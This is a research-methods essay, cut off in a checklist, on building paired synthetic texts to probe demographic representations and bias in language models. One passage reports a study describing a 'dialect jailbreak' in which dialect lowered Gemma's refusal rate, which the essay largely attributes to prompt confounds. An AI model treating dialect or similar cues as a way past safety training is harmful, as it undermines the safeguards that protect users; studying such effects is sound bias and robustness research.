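# Synthetic contrast sets for probing demographic representations in language models

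## What a synthetic contrast set is and what it can show

A synthetic contrast set is a collection of paired artificial texts, where the two texts in each pair should differ in only one attribute. Researchers use these sets to find out whether and where a language model represents attributes such as race, gender or age. They run both texts of each pair through the model, record its internal activations, and look for a difference that recurs across pairs. The texts signal the attribute through a demographic cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) covers four kinds of cue: names, dialects, earlier conversations and explicitly stated labels.

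### One pair, followed through a model

Two applicants for a financial analyst job each have six years of experience, a college degree and two referrals. One is named Connor and the other Lakesha. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) filled a template with thousands of profiles like these and had two small open models answer "Yes" or "No" to each.

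Google's Gemma 2B Instruct, one of the two, shows what happens between the text and the answer. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers and passes the lists through 18 layers in sequence. Each layer recomputes every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers in a token's list after a given layer are called its activations at that layer. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 1,800 such lists, or about 3.7 million numbers. The model produces its answer from the list at the last token.

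Suppose two applications differ only in the name, which comes before the qualifications. The text before the name is identical, so its activations are too, and they first differ at the name. The words "six years of experience" are the same in both applications, but their activations differ a little because the model computes them partly from the name. At the last token, just before "Yes" or "No", any remaining difference must come from the name. Nguyen and Tan found a strong representation of race at that position.

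Subtracting Lakesha's list from Connor's gives another list of 2,048 numbers. If each applicant's list is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the result is an arrow from Lakesha's point to Connor's. A single arrow doesn't isolate race, because the two names also differ in the gender they suggest, in spelling and in how common they are. Researchers therefore average the differences over many names and contexts, and they balance the names so that gender does not line up with race. The average gives a direction along which the activations of the two groups differ overall. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe this difference of means as the standard way to find such a direction. The method needs few prompts. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) includes directions for age, gender,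 status and wealth, each computed from 30 matched pairs of prompts.

The other common tool is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts one group if the total is high and the other if it is low. Researchers fit the weights on some texts and test the probe on others. The weights form a direction, which may differ from the one the averages give. One direction may not be enough. Nguyen and Tan got their best results on Gemma with a race subspace (a set of directions treated together) of 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the dimensions in the model's activations.

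### Where the method comes from

The paired design comes from labour economics. Economists had long found it hard to show discrimination with survey data, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record, and these might explain any gap in outcomes. To avoid this problem, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They randomly assigned each résumé either a very White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a very African-American-sounding one, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of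 experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the gap in callbacks has to come from the names. They caution that their experiment measures the effect of how a name sounds, that some employers may not have noticed the name, and that a callback is not a job. Each employer also received up to four different résumés, so the groups were comparable only on average, over thousands of résumés. A language model that starts afresh with every prompt retains nothing from earlier résumés, so a researcher can submit résumés that differ only in the name, such as Connor or Lakesha, as often as needed.

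The term "contrast set" comes from language processing, where it had a different meaning. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) addressed tests that a model can pass for the wrong reasons. In one widely used dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does. A model can therefore rule out "follows" by spotting one of these words. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test examples that change the correct answer. For example, a caption correctly says that two chow dogs stand face to face in a picture, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Under their consistency measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every variant correctly. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models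 scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. They concede that a contrast set has "only negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model follows a wrong rule, but success does not show that it follows the right one, because nobody can write out every nearby case.

The experimenter knows beforehand what a good result looks like both in Gardner's sets, where the edit should change the answer, and in the résumé experiment, where it should change nothing. With activations, there is no correct value to compare against. Different text produces different activations, so a difference between Connor's and Lakesha's is expected. It is not in itself a fault, since a model that has to address a letter to Lakesha must encode her name somehow. An employer also gives one outcome per résumé, while a model produces millions of activations, some of which will separate two groups by chance.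 *Why2Speak* (2026) guards against one version of this problem, in which a researcher picks the best-scoring layer on the same data used for the reported score, making that score too high.

### The person in the text and the person typing

Connor and Lakesha are people someone else describes to the model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) presents a large set of this type. It has a template for each of 70 decisions, such as whether a firm should make a job offer to a 30-year-old white female accountant. Swapping age, race and gender in the templates produced 9,450 questions.

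Other studies concern the user, whom the text may not explicitly describe. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations, controlling both how users introduced themselves and what they talked about. In one example, a male user discusses clothing design, and the model, Gemma 2 9B, infers that he is a woman.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for fairness. "First-person" fairness is owed to the user, and "third-person" fairness is owed to people being evaluated. They suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The user and the person being evaluated can also appear in the same chat, as in their example of Lakisha writing a reference letter for Emily. A direction computed from descriptions of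 candidates like Emily may or may not encode anything about Lakisha, and researchers need to test this separately before claiming that it does.

Contrast sets that vary the person described in a prompt are usually built to audit for discrimination. Karvonen and Marks give a good reason to extend the audit to the model's internal representations. Instructions against bias worked well in simple hiring prompts, but when the prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Anyone who relied on those explanations or tested only the simple prompts would have missed the bias.

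For users, the concern is often hidden personalization. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, give the examples of a user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration or uses the phrase "no cap" and then gets recommendations shifted towards what the model associates with such people. The user cannot see or contest this adjustment.

Privacy is another motive. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed the messages in which users stated their demographics, and had a model guess them from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the guesses scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified half of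 the women as men and put no user aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. Because the model was asked to guess, these results show only what it can infer from the text. Activations could help show whether a model also makes such guesses when nobody asks.

Real data with reliable labels would be the natural material for these studies, but it is hard to get. Tamkin and colleagues note that audits in real organisations take a lot of resources, run into privacy and ethical limits, and cannot cover applications that do not exist yet. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found no suitable labelled chats readily available and generated their own. The shortage has since eased. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections with self-reported demographics, containing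 some 34,500 conversations from about 2,700 people. But more real data does not provide matched pairs, because nobody has the same conversation twice as two different people. In real logs, a user's group is also correlated with what the user chose to talk about. Synthetic pairs give researchers control over these differences but are less realistic.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

When a study reports finding a race direction, that might mean that race can be read from the activations, that the probe picks up more than the wording of the text, that the model uses what the probe reads, or that the finding holds on real data. It is easy to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

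Readability is the easiest to establish. It requires only a probe that classifies held-out texts well above chance, and high scores are common. In the simulated conversations of Neplenbroek and colleagues, probes reached 100% accuracy on user introductions in all three models tested. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique, Belinkov (2021) notes that probes also extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so a high score is not impressive on its own.

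It is especially hard to tell whether a probe detects more than the wording in a contrast set, because the wording that identifies the group is the only thing that differs. A classifier that sees only the text, with no access to the model, can learn that "Lakesha" belongs to one group and "Connor" to the other. Its score is the text floor, and a probe is informative about the model only to the extent that it beats that score. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for authorship rather than demographics, compares its probes with classifiers that get only letter sequences, word sequences or surface statistics such as text length. *Why2Speak* compares probes for a model's decision whether to intervene with a text-only classifier, and found that the probes were ahead "only modestly" before the model had reasoned about the case but by a large margin afterwards.

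A probe can score above the text floor and still detect information the model never uses. Researchers train the probe on activations from a finished model, and as Belinkov stresses, a good score shows only that those activations correlate with a label. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes too. Yan and colleagues first compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue, and found that the size of the activation difference correlated with how much the film recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. To test for a causal effect, they then removed the cue's direction from the activations in three of their five models. They could often suppress the cue's influence this way, though how selectively depended on the model and the attribute.

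Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's stereotyped matching of professions to race and gender, but the model could still recognise which groups names belong to. If recognition and bias can rely on partly separate features, evidence that a direction matters for recognising names does not show whether it matters for hiring.

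Results on real data are mixed so far. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, most beat the baselines in some later layers, but their scores were low. For one model and collection, they generally stayed below 0.3 out of 1. The 100% above came from a much easier task, in which the user either announced an age or a gender or gave no demographic information at all. Real users seldom announce these things. Karvonen and Marks got better results when they studied the person described in the prompt rather than the user. They computed directions from Tamkin's synthetic prompts, neutralised them while models screened real résumés with altered demographic signals, and brought the bias below 2.5% in every setting they tried.

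A study can support one of the four claims without supporting the ones before it. For example, a model might reject Lakesha based only on the spelling of her name. An intervention would then succeed even though the activations held no information beyond the wording. The evidence a study needs therefore depends on its purpose. A study aimed at removing bias from a résumé screener needs evidence of use and evidence from real résumés, but it doesn't need to beat the text floor. To warn that chatbots form representations of their users, a study needs a reading that goes beyond the wording and holds up in real conversations, whether or not those representations ever change a reply.

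## Choosing the demographic signal

A prompt can indicate that someone is Black by saying so, giving the name Lakesha, using African American English, or including an earlier conversation with a Black user. Many studies pick one of these cues and report the result as an effect of race. This is risky because most cues change something besides race, so a direction computed from the contrast pairs will include those other differences too.

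### What each cue brings along

An explicit label is the cleanest cue because changing "Black" to "White" in a sentence about the user alters one word and keeps the prompt's length, grammar and topic the same. But people rarely state their race before asking about a symptom. A model may also treat the statement as a request for a tailored answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the strong effects of labels in its experiments.

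Names are more realistic. They appear on résumés, in email signatures and in chatbots' memory of their users. They also carry information about social class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. Names that highly educated Black mothers tended to choose, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be perceived as Black than names that less educated Black mothers tended to choose, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who keeps only the names that people most readily recognise as Black will therefore tend to select for class too. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, reached the same conclusion from five studies.

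Butler and Homola still defend the use of names. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, they used an audit with many aliases, together with public records, to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else. Their evidence concerns human readers, though, and a model may react to features of a name that people ignore. Names may also suggest age, and Johfre (2020) points out in *What Age Is in a Name?* that earlier pretests of names for race did not ask how old people imagined the bearer to be. Gaddis notes that most Black parents do not give their children distinctive names, so results for DaShawn and Tanisha may not hold for the majority.

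A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps some names whole and splits others, a difference that human readers can't see but that matters for activations. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. The share was highest for White men's names (64.8%) and lowest for Black women's (12.1%). Differences in frequency and length accounted for only part of the gap. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) had already examined token counts as a source of name bias in older models such as BERT and GPT-2.

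To test whether splitting a name into several tokens matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names with the same race and gender associations and similar frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They then measured, at an intermediate layer, the probability of adjectives relevant to a task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship application. Averaged over three models, single-token names scored higher for promise, competence and trustworthiness, and also for clinical concern. The effect was clear in Qwen3-4B, tiny in Llama-3.1-8B and reversed for lending in Ministral-3-3B. Single-token names may also be more common in the training data, which Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe. Even so, a "race" direction computed from names with unmatched token counts could partly be a direction for single-token names.

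Dialect, by contrast, conveys group membership through the wording of the whole text. African American English has its own consistent grammar, including the habitual "be" in "he be working", which describes something a person does regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in this dialect or in standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked what the writer was like. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. When the question named African Americans directly, the same models gave much more positive descriptions, so a study using only labels would have missed the prejudice.

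Dialect is hard to vary on its own because it changes formality along with grammar, and in real writing it is correlated with topic. Hofmann and colleagues therefore ran their tests both on translations with the same meaning and on unmatched texts, and got broadly consistent results. Results also depend on which grammatical features the text contains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) paired 17,479 real tweets with standard English translations and tested which continuations six open models preferred. The preference for standard English was strongest where the tweet contained negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

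Dialect text that a model writes from scratch may have the wrong mix of features. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared model-written text with recorded interviews and tweets. A Llama model used habitual "be" 14% as often as human speakers did. The life stories that models invented for Black interviewees often featured poverty, absent fathers and neighbourhood violence. A contrast set built from these stories would mix dialect with stereotyped content. Even authentic dialect does not reliably indicate race, since many Black Americans do not speak it and some of its speakers are not Black.

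For studies of users, Weeber and colleagues consider earlier conversations the most realistic cue, because every prompt after the first in a chat has a history. A history also contains the most information besides the demographic cue, including topic (which can itself change a model's advice), length, tone and the model's previous replies. Researchers can choose conversations that open with the same request, but the rest will still differ.

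### The same questions under four cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, measures how much the choice of cue matters when the questions stay the same. The team started with 501 questions about healthcare, salaries and legal problems whose correct answers should not depend on the user's race or gender. They expanded these to 14,440 questions by recombining symptoms, job profiles, legal scenarios and cities. Each question asked for "Yes", "No" or a dollar figure and appeared in 1,025 versions: 600 with a name, 400 with an earlier conversation, 23 with a label, one in African American English and one with no cue. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2.

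The names came from three published lists, and the conversations came from two collections of real chats. The model received names and labels as a short memory note about the user. For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the questions. A native speaker checked all 546 building blocks used to assemble the translated prompts and corrected two.

To compare cues, Tonneau and colleagues first calculated how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer with no cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. For cues signalling the same race, the averages were:

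| Cues compared | Correlation of response shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The lists have few names in common, yet their shifts correlate at 0.99. This is weak evidence that both lists capture race, because shifts for Black names and White names also correlate at about 0.99. Most of the shift must therefore come from something the two sets of names share, such as a memory note with a name in it. Labels come in the same kind of note, which may explain part of their 0.84 correlation with names.

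Across all cues, shifts for different races under the same cue correlated at 0.98, while shifts for the same race under different cues correlated at only 0.66. How the prompt signalled race therefore mattered more than which race it signalled. This is a serious problem for personalization studies that compare a cued prompt with an uncued one. It is less of a problem for a contrast pair in which both texts have a memory note, because subtracting one from the other largely cancels the note's effect.

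Even with the effect of format cancelled, different cues can give conflicting results about bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by that for White users, separately for each cue, task and model. In 8 of the 9 combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave opposite results for which group did better, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in 8 of 9. The gaps were mostly a few per cent. For GPT-5.2's legal answers, for example, the ratio ran from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue, so auditors using different cues could reach opposite conclusions about whether "Yes" was more common for Black or White users.

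They also asked how often a study using a single cue would reach a different conclusion from most of the others. For race, 23 of 71 single-cue conclusions (32.4%) disagreed with the majority. For gender, 22.6% did. The paper describes these as cases where an audit would get the direction wrong, which is too strong. Each conclusion could be that the model favours Black users, favours White users or treats them equally, so a cue that shows no gap where most cues show one also counts as a disagreement. The majority could also be wrong. Three of the cues in each comparison are name lists that behave almost identically, which may be why names seldom disagreed with the majority while dialect disagreed in 6 of 9 combinations. The sign reversals are better evidence because they don't depend on treating any cue as the standard.

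Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison with seven models, 1,666 questions and 10.5 million responses. They used names, labels and conversation histories but not dialect. Names and labels appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where a chatbot's operator normally puts instructions. The histories were written either by people or by a model. Answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations are much higher than the figures above, but they compare the answers themselves rather than the shifts from an uncued baseline. If a symptom is alarming enough, a model will recommend a doctor under every cue, and this alone raises the correlation.

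Their tests for differences between groups are less reassuring. Out of 24 combinations of task and attribute, names in the system prompt produced significant differences in 1, conversations written by people in 9, and labels in the user's message in 20. At least one other cue exactly reproduced the differences found with conversations in only 2 of those 9 combinations. On two tasks, labels reversed the ordering of Black and White users that conversations often produced. Some of the differences found with conversations may be specific to the chats used, since there were only five per group and nobody controlled their topics.

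### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues found two causes. One is that models recognise the intended group far more often from some cues than from others. The researchers showed each model the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the share of prompts with Black cues for which each model identified the user as Black, along with two measures of how the cue changed the text. The reading grade estimates the school grade needed to follow the text, based on word and sentence length.

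| Cue | Llama-3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 | Average length in words | Change in reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | 49 | +1.6 |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | 48 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | 42 | −0.7 |
| Conversation history | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | 182–288 | +4.5 to +5.1 |
| No cue | – | – | – | 42 | baseline (6.1) |

The results for names vary widely with the list used. GPT-5.2 identified 35.6% of users as Black when their names came from a list based on voter files, which includes Jadarius and Quanisha, but only 8.6% when their names came from a list that includes Jackson and Natasha. In a contrast set built from the second list, GPT-5.2 would not identify most of the users as Black.

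The other cause is that cues change the prompt's linguistic features as well as its demographic signal. Conversation histories make the prompt several times longer, more polite and much more positive in tone. Dialect leaves the length unchanged but simplifies the sentences, at least according to tools developed for standard English. In regressions, reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, and the race the model inferred predicted them in seven. Where inferred race mattered, it had more influence than the race the researchers intended to signal. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, but only $238 higher when the cue was intended to signal a Black user.

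With so many prompts, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant in these regressions, and for Llama-3.1 the predictors explained less than 5% of the variation. The model also infers race from the whole text, so the inferred race may be a proxy for unmeasured features.

OLMo-2 never answered "Black" for a prompt in African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model. When the question was in dialect, OLMo-2 recommended medical care about 8% more often, answered "Yes" to legal questions about 4% more often, and suggested salaries about 8% lower. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue's linguistic form can change a model's behaviour without any measurable inference about race.

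That is the most natural reading, but it rests on what OLMo-2 answered when asked, and OLMo-2 failed to identify a third of the users whom a label explicitly described as Black. The model might encode something about race in its activations that does not show up in its answer, and a probe could test for this. Reading grade doesn't fully explain the gap either. Within the dialect prompts, reading grade significantly predicted OLMo-2's medical and legal answers but not its salaries. Without further evidence, a researcher can say that OLMo-2 responds to African American English, but not that it responds to the user's race.

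### Stating an identity or sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, directly compared stated identity with dialect. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English, with no stated identity. Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when he claimed to be White, and far less often when the instruction was in dialect. They call this lower refusal rate a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

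The prompts suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap. The stated profiles also describe the user as male and a sales executive, details that are absent from the dialect instructions. Almost all the refusals were "soft", such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were explicit refusals on policy grounds. Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to the Black profile, 116 to African American English and 95 to standard English with no profile. So adding a personal profile apparently made Gemma less compliant, while African American English did not make it more compliant than an ordinary request did. The comparison between the Black and White profiles is more convincing, because only one word differs.

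The dialect cue is also rather crude. It begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", but the sentence to be completed is in standard English. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that such prompts may not capture how native speakers write, and say they wanted to isolate the model's response to well-known dialect markers.

The way a researcher presents a cue can also change the result. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets in African American English and their standard English translations on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was generally larger when the models rated both versions together than when they rated each alone, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for explicit cues,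 but their explicit questions named African Americans as a group and contained no dialect text. Explicit cues therefore do not consistently understate or exaggerate bias. Because side-by-side presentation can increase bias, it is better to run the two texts in a contrast pair separately unless the real task is a comparison.

### Is standard English the White version?

A prompt that names Lakesha can be paired with one that names Emily, but dialect has no such obvious counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared African American English with unmarked standard American English, which people of every race use. A critic can object that this comparison may capture the difference between dialect and standard, or between informal and formal, rather than between Black and White.

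Tonneau and colleagues accept that standard English does not mark a user as White the way a name can, but argue that a distinctively White dialect would also signal region or class. They also argue that standard English works as a White baseline in practice, because Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 classified the user as White for nearly all unmarked prompts, and because African American English shifts the classification away from White more than any other implicit cue does. The choice of baseline does not affect their correlations between cues for the same race, since every cue is measured against the same standard English prompts.

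Their own figures support this reply for only one of the three models, Llama-3.1, which identified slightly more users as Black from dialect (14.5%) than from the best list of names (11.2%). GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown" for unmarked prompts, and the voter-file names were a much stronger signal to it than dialect. OLMo-2 classified users as White almost regardless of dialect, so by its own classifications the two versions of a prompt did not come from a Black and a White user.

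Hofmann and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by also testing Appalachian English, another stigmatised American dialect, and standard English with random noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against unusual text could adequately explain the stereotypes they had found. This does not settle the matter for newer models or for salary advice, but it is the right kind of control. A study that computes a direction from dialect pairs can similarly check whether Appalachian English or noisy text also moves the activations along that direction.

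### Auditing a cue before use

Tonneau and colleagues recommend auditing each cue for how strongly it signals the group to the model, what linguistic features it introduces, and what other social attributes it conveys. For a contrast set, the important question is how these differ between the two sides of a pair, because whatever both sides share will largely cancel. A workable audit looks like this:

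1. Write down whose attribute the cue should signal and where the model would meet it in practice. A name suits a study of résumés. For a chatbot that remembers earlier chats, conversation histories are closer to real use, and a label is mainly useful as a clean reference.

2. Ask the model under study to identify the group from the finished prompts, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Include prompts with no cue, and record the results separately for each group and each list of names. If the model rarely identifies the group, the cue may still change its behaviour, but the study should describe the result as an effect of the cue.

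3. Compare the two sides on length, reading grade, tone and politeness. Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and for names, match the number of tokens and how common the names are.

4. Ask people what else the cue suggests. For names, raters should judge class and age as well as race. For dialect, native speakers should check that the text sounds natural, keeps its meaning and adds no stereotyped content. For conversations, list the topics on each side and look for imbalances.

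5. Add controls that carry the suspected confound without the intended signal. These could be names from the same racial group that differ in class or token count, a second dialect, or different conversations from users in the same group. If the controls produce a difference as large as the main pairs do, replace the cue or narrow the claim.

6. Repeat the study with at least one cue of a different type, since a second list of names is a weak check. Report each cue's result and the range across cues, and distinguish cues that show no difference from cues that reverse it.

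## Writing the pairs and checking what else differs

How researchers put a cue into a text determines what else changes along with the cue. They can fill slots in a template, have a language model rewrite a text with one attribute changed, or have a model play a user who has the attribute. Templates give the most control and the least natural text, and role-play gives the reverse.

### Filling slots in a template

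A template is a text with gaps, such as "[NAME] has six years of experience and two referrals". The two versions differ only in what fills the gaps and in any words that have to agree with it, such as pronouns.

A good example is the discrimination dataset of Tamkin and colleagues, which Karvonen and Marks later used to compute their directions. A language model generated 96 topics for decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and the team reduced these to 70 templates. The explicit version fills each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gives 9,450 prompts. A second version replaces the stated race and gender with a name that suggests them.

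Because every scenario appears with every combination of attributes, no group gets more of the risky loans or the strong job applications than another. The text outside the slots is less well controlled, because Tamkin and colleagues had a model fill the slots and smooth the grammar. The result reads better than mechanical substitution, but the wording can vary between versions. Anyone who reuses the dataset should compare the two sides of each pair word by word before assuming that only the attribute differs. Counting the templates is also worthwhile, since Karvonen and Marks describe the dataset as having 116.

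Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, also cross fixed scenarios with group markers, but they use the results as writing prompts for Llama 3.3 70B. In one pair, both prompts are for a story in Spanish about Ana, who has a work meeting. She is a blind person in one prompt and a person wearing glasses in the other.

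Only the prompts are minimal pairs here, and the stories the model generates from them can differ in any way. Stories about people with disabilities more often had phrases such as "turned into an inspiration", while the control stories had more shared laughter and enjoyment of the scenery. This difference is Desimone and Alonso Alemany's finding, but it would be a problem for someone who wants a direction for disability, because a direction computed from the stories would partly be a direction for uplifting prose. The prompts are the safer input, although they don't match perfectly either, since "una persona ciega" is three words long and "una persona con anteojos" is four.

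### Rewriting a text with one attribute changed

A researcher who wants more natural material can start from real text and ask a model to change only one attribute. The topic and most of the content should stay the same, but the two versions will also differ in whatever the model tends to "improve" when it rewrites.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how unintended changes in a rewrite can lead to wrong conclusions. The paper studies how attributes such as length or sentiment affect the scores that reward models give a language model's responses during training. In one test, the researchers chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. They told GPT-4o to make these reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6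 to −5.6. Someone comparing the originals with the rewrites would conclude that initial vowels lower the score.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If *x* is a text that has the attribute, Re(*x*, 0) is a rewrite without it, and *f* is the measured score, the obvious comparison is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(Re(*x*, 0)).

Reber and colleagues replace the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, in which the model has put the attribute back:

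*f*(Re(Re(*x*, 0), 1)) − *f*(Re(*x*, 0)).

Both texts have now been through the rewriting model, so both have corrected spelling. The typo-ridden review also scored −5.6 after the second rewrite, and the false effect disappeared. Averaged over many reviews, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos the team added, while the single rewrite's error grew with the number of typos. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60.

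The same subtraction could be done with activations instead of scores, but Reber and colleagues tested neither activations nor demographic attributes. Their proof assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the attribute. The first assumption seems doubtful for dialect. A model that turns standard English into African American English may simplify the sentences or add slang, and it probably makes different unwanted changes when it rewrites in the other direction, so the side effects would not cancel.

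Rewriting twice is still a useful diagnostic. If the second rewrite does not restore the original, something besides the attribute has changed. In another of their examples, a review begins "My girlfriend once brought around *The Zombie Chronicles*". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o wrote "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend". The score barely moved, so checking scores alone would have missed the change in meaning.

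### Having a model play the user

For studies of users, a researcher can tell one model to play a 70-year-old woman, for example, and have it chat with another model, much as Chen and colleagues did to get their labelled conversations. The instruction fixes the attribute and can also fix the topic and the number of turns, but everything the simulated user writes can still vary.

The result is two groups of conversations that are comparable only on average. They also reflect how the generating model portrays each group's speech, which may be as stereotyped as the life stories that Dunlap and McCoy examined. A probe trained on these conversations may learn the generator's stereotypes, which are easier to detect than the traits of real users. Assigning the same topics to both groups removes one obvious difference but makes the conversations less realistic, since real groups differ somewhat in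 what they ask about.

### What went wrong in earlier pair datasets

People wrote many of the earlier pairs by hand, but this did not guarantee quality. For CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 dataset for measuring stereotypes, writers composed a stereotypical sentence about a marginalised group and then rewrote it about another group. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) gives the example of "Women don't know how to drive", with "Men" replacing "Women" in the second sentence. The two sentences could differ in more than one word. The bias measure was the share of pairs in which a model assigned the words common to both sentences a higher probability in the version about the marginalised group.

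Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, audited CrowS-Pairs, the similar StereoSet, and two datasets built around pronouns and occupations. They found many kinds of faults. Some pairs changed several things at once or compared two groups that are not counterparts. Others indicated the group only indirectly, differed in length, or contained spelling and grammar mistakes. Some did not express a meaningful stereotype.

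All four datasets predate current chat models, so the audit is mainly useful as a list of mistakes to look for. Névéol and colleagues published a revised CrowS-Pairs in 2022 that tried to fix the incorrect samples. Researchers still use the older datasets, though. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compares StereoSet with CrowS-Pairs while acknowledging "considerable noise and issues" in both.

More importantly, researchers have since changed how they build the pairs. Tamkin and colleagues, like Desimone and Alonso Alemany, combine a fixed scenario with each marker in a list instead of asking someone to rewrite each sentence. Any clumsy wording in the scenario is then the same for every group, so much of its effect cancels when one side of a pair is subtracted from the other. In a hand-written pair, a mistake may appear on only one side and look like an effect of the group.

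### Checks, in order

The checks below start with the labels, because nothing done later can fix a mislabelled pair. All but the last can be run before computing any activations.

**Label consistency.** Each text should convey its labeled attribute and contain nothing that contradicts it. A template that calls Lakesha "he" in its second sentence fails, and so does text from a simulated 70-year-old who mentions sitting school exams next week.

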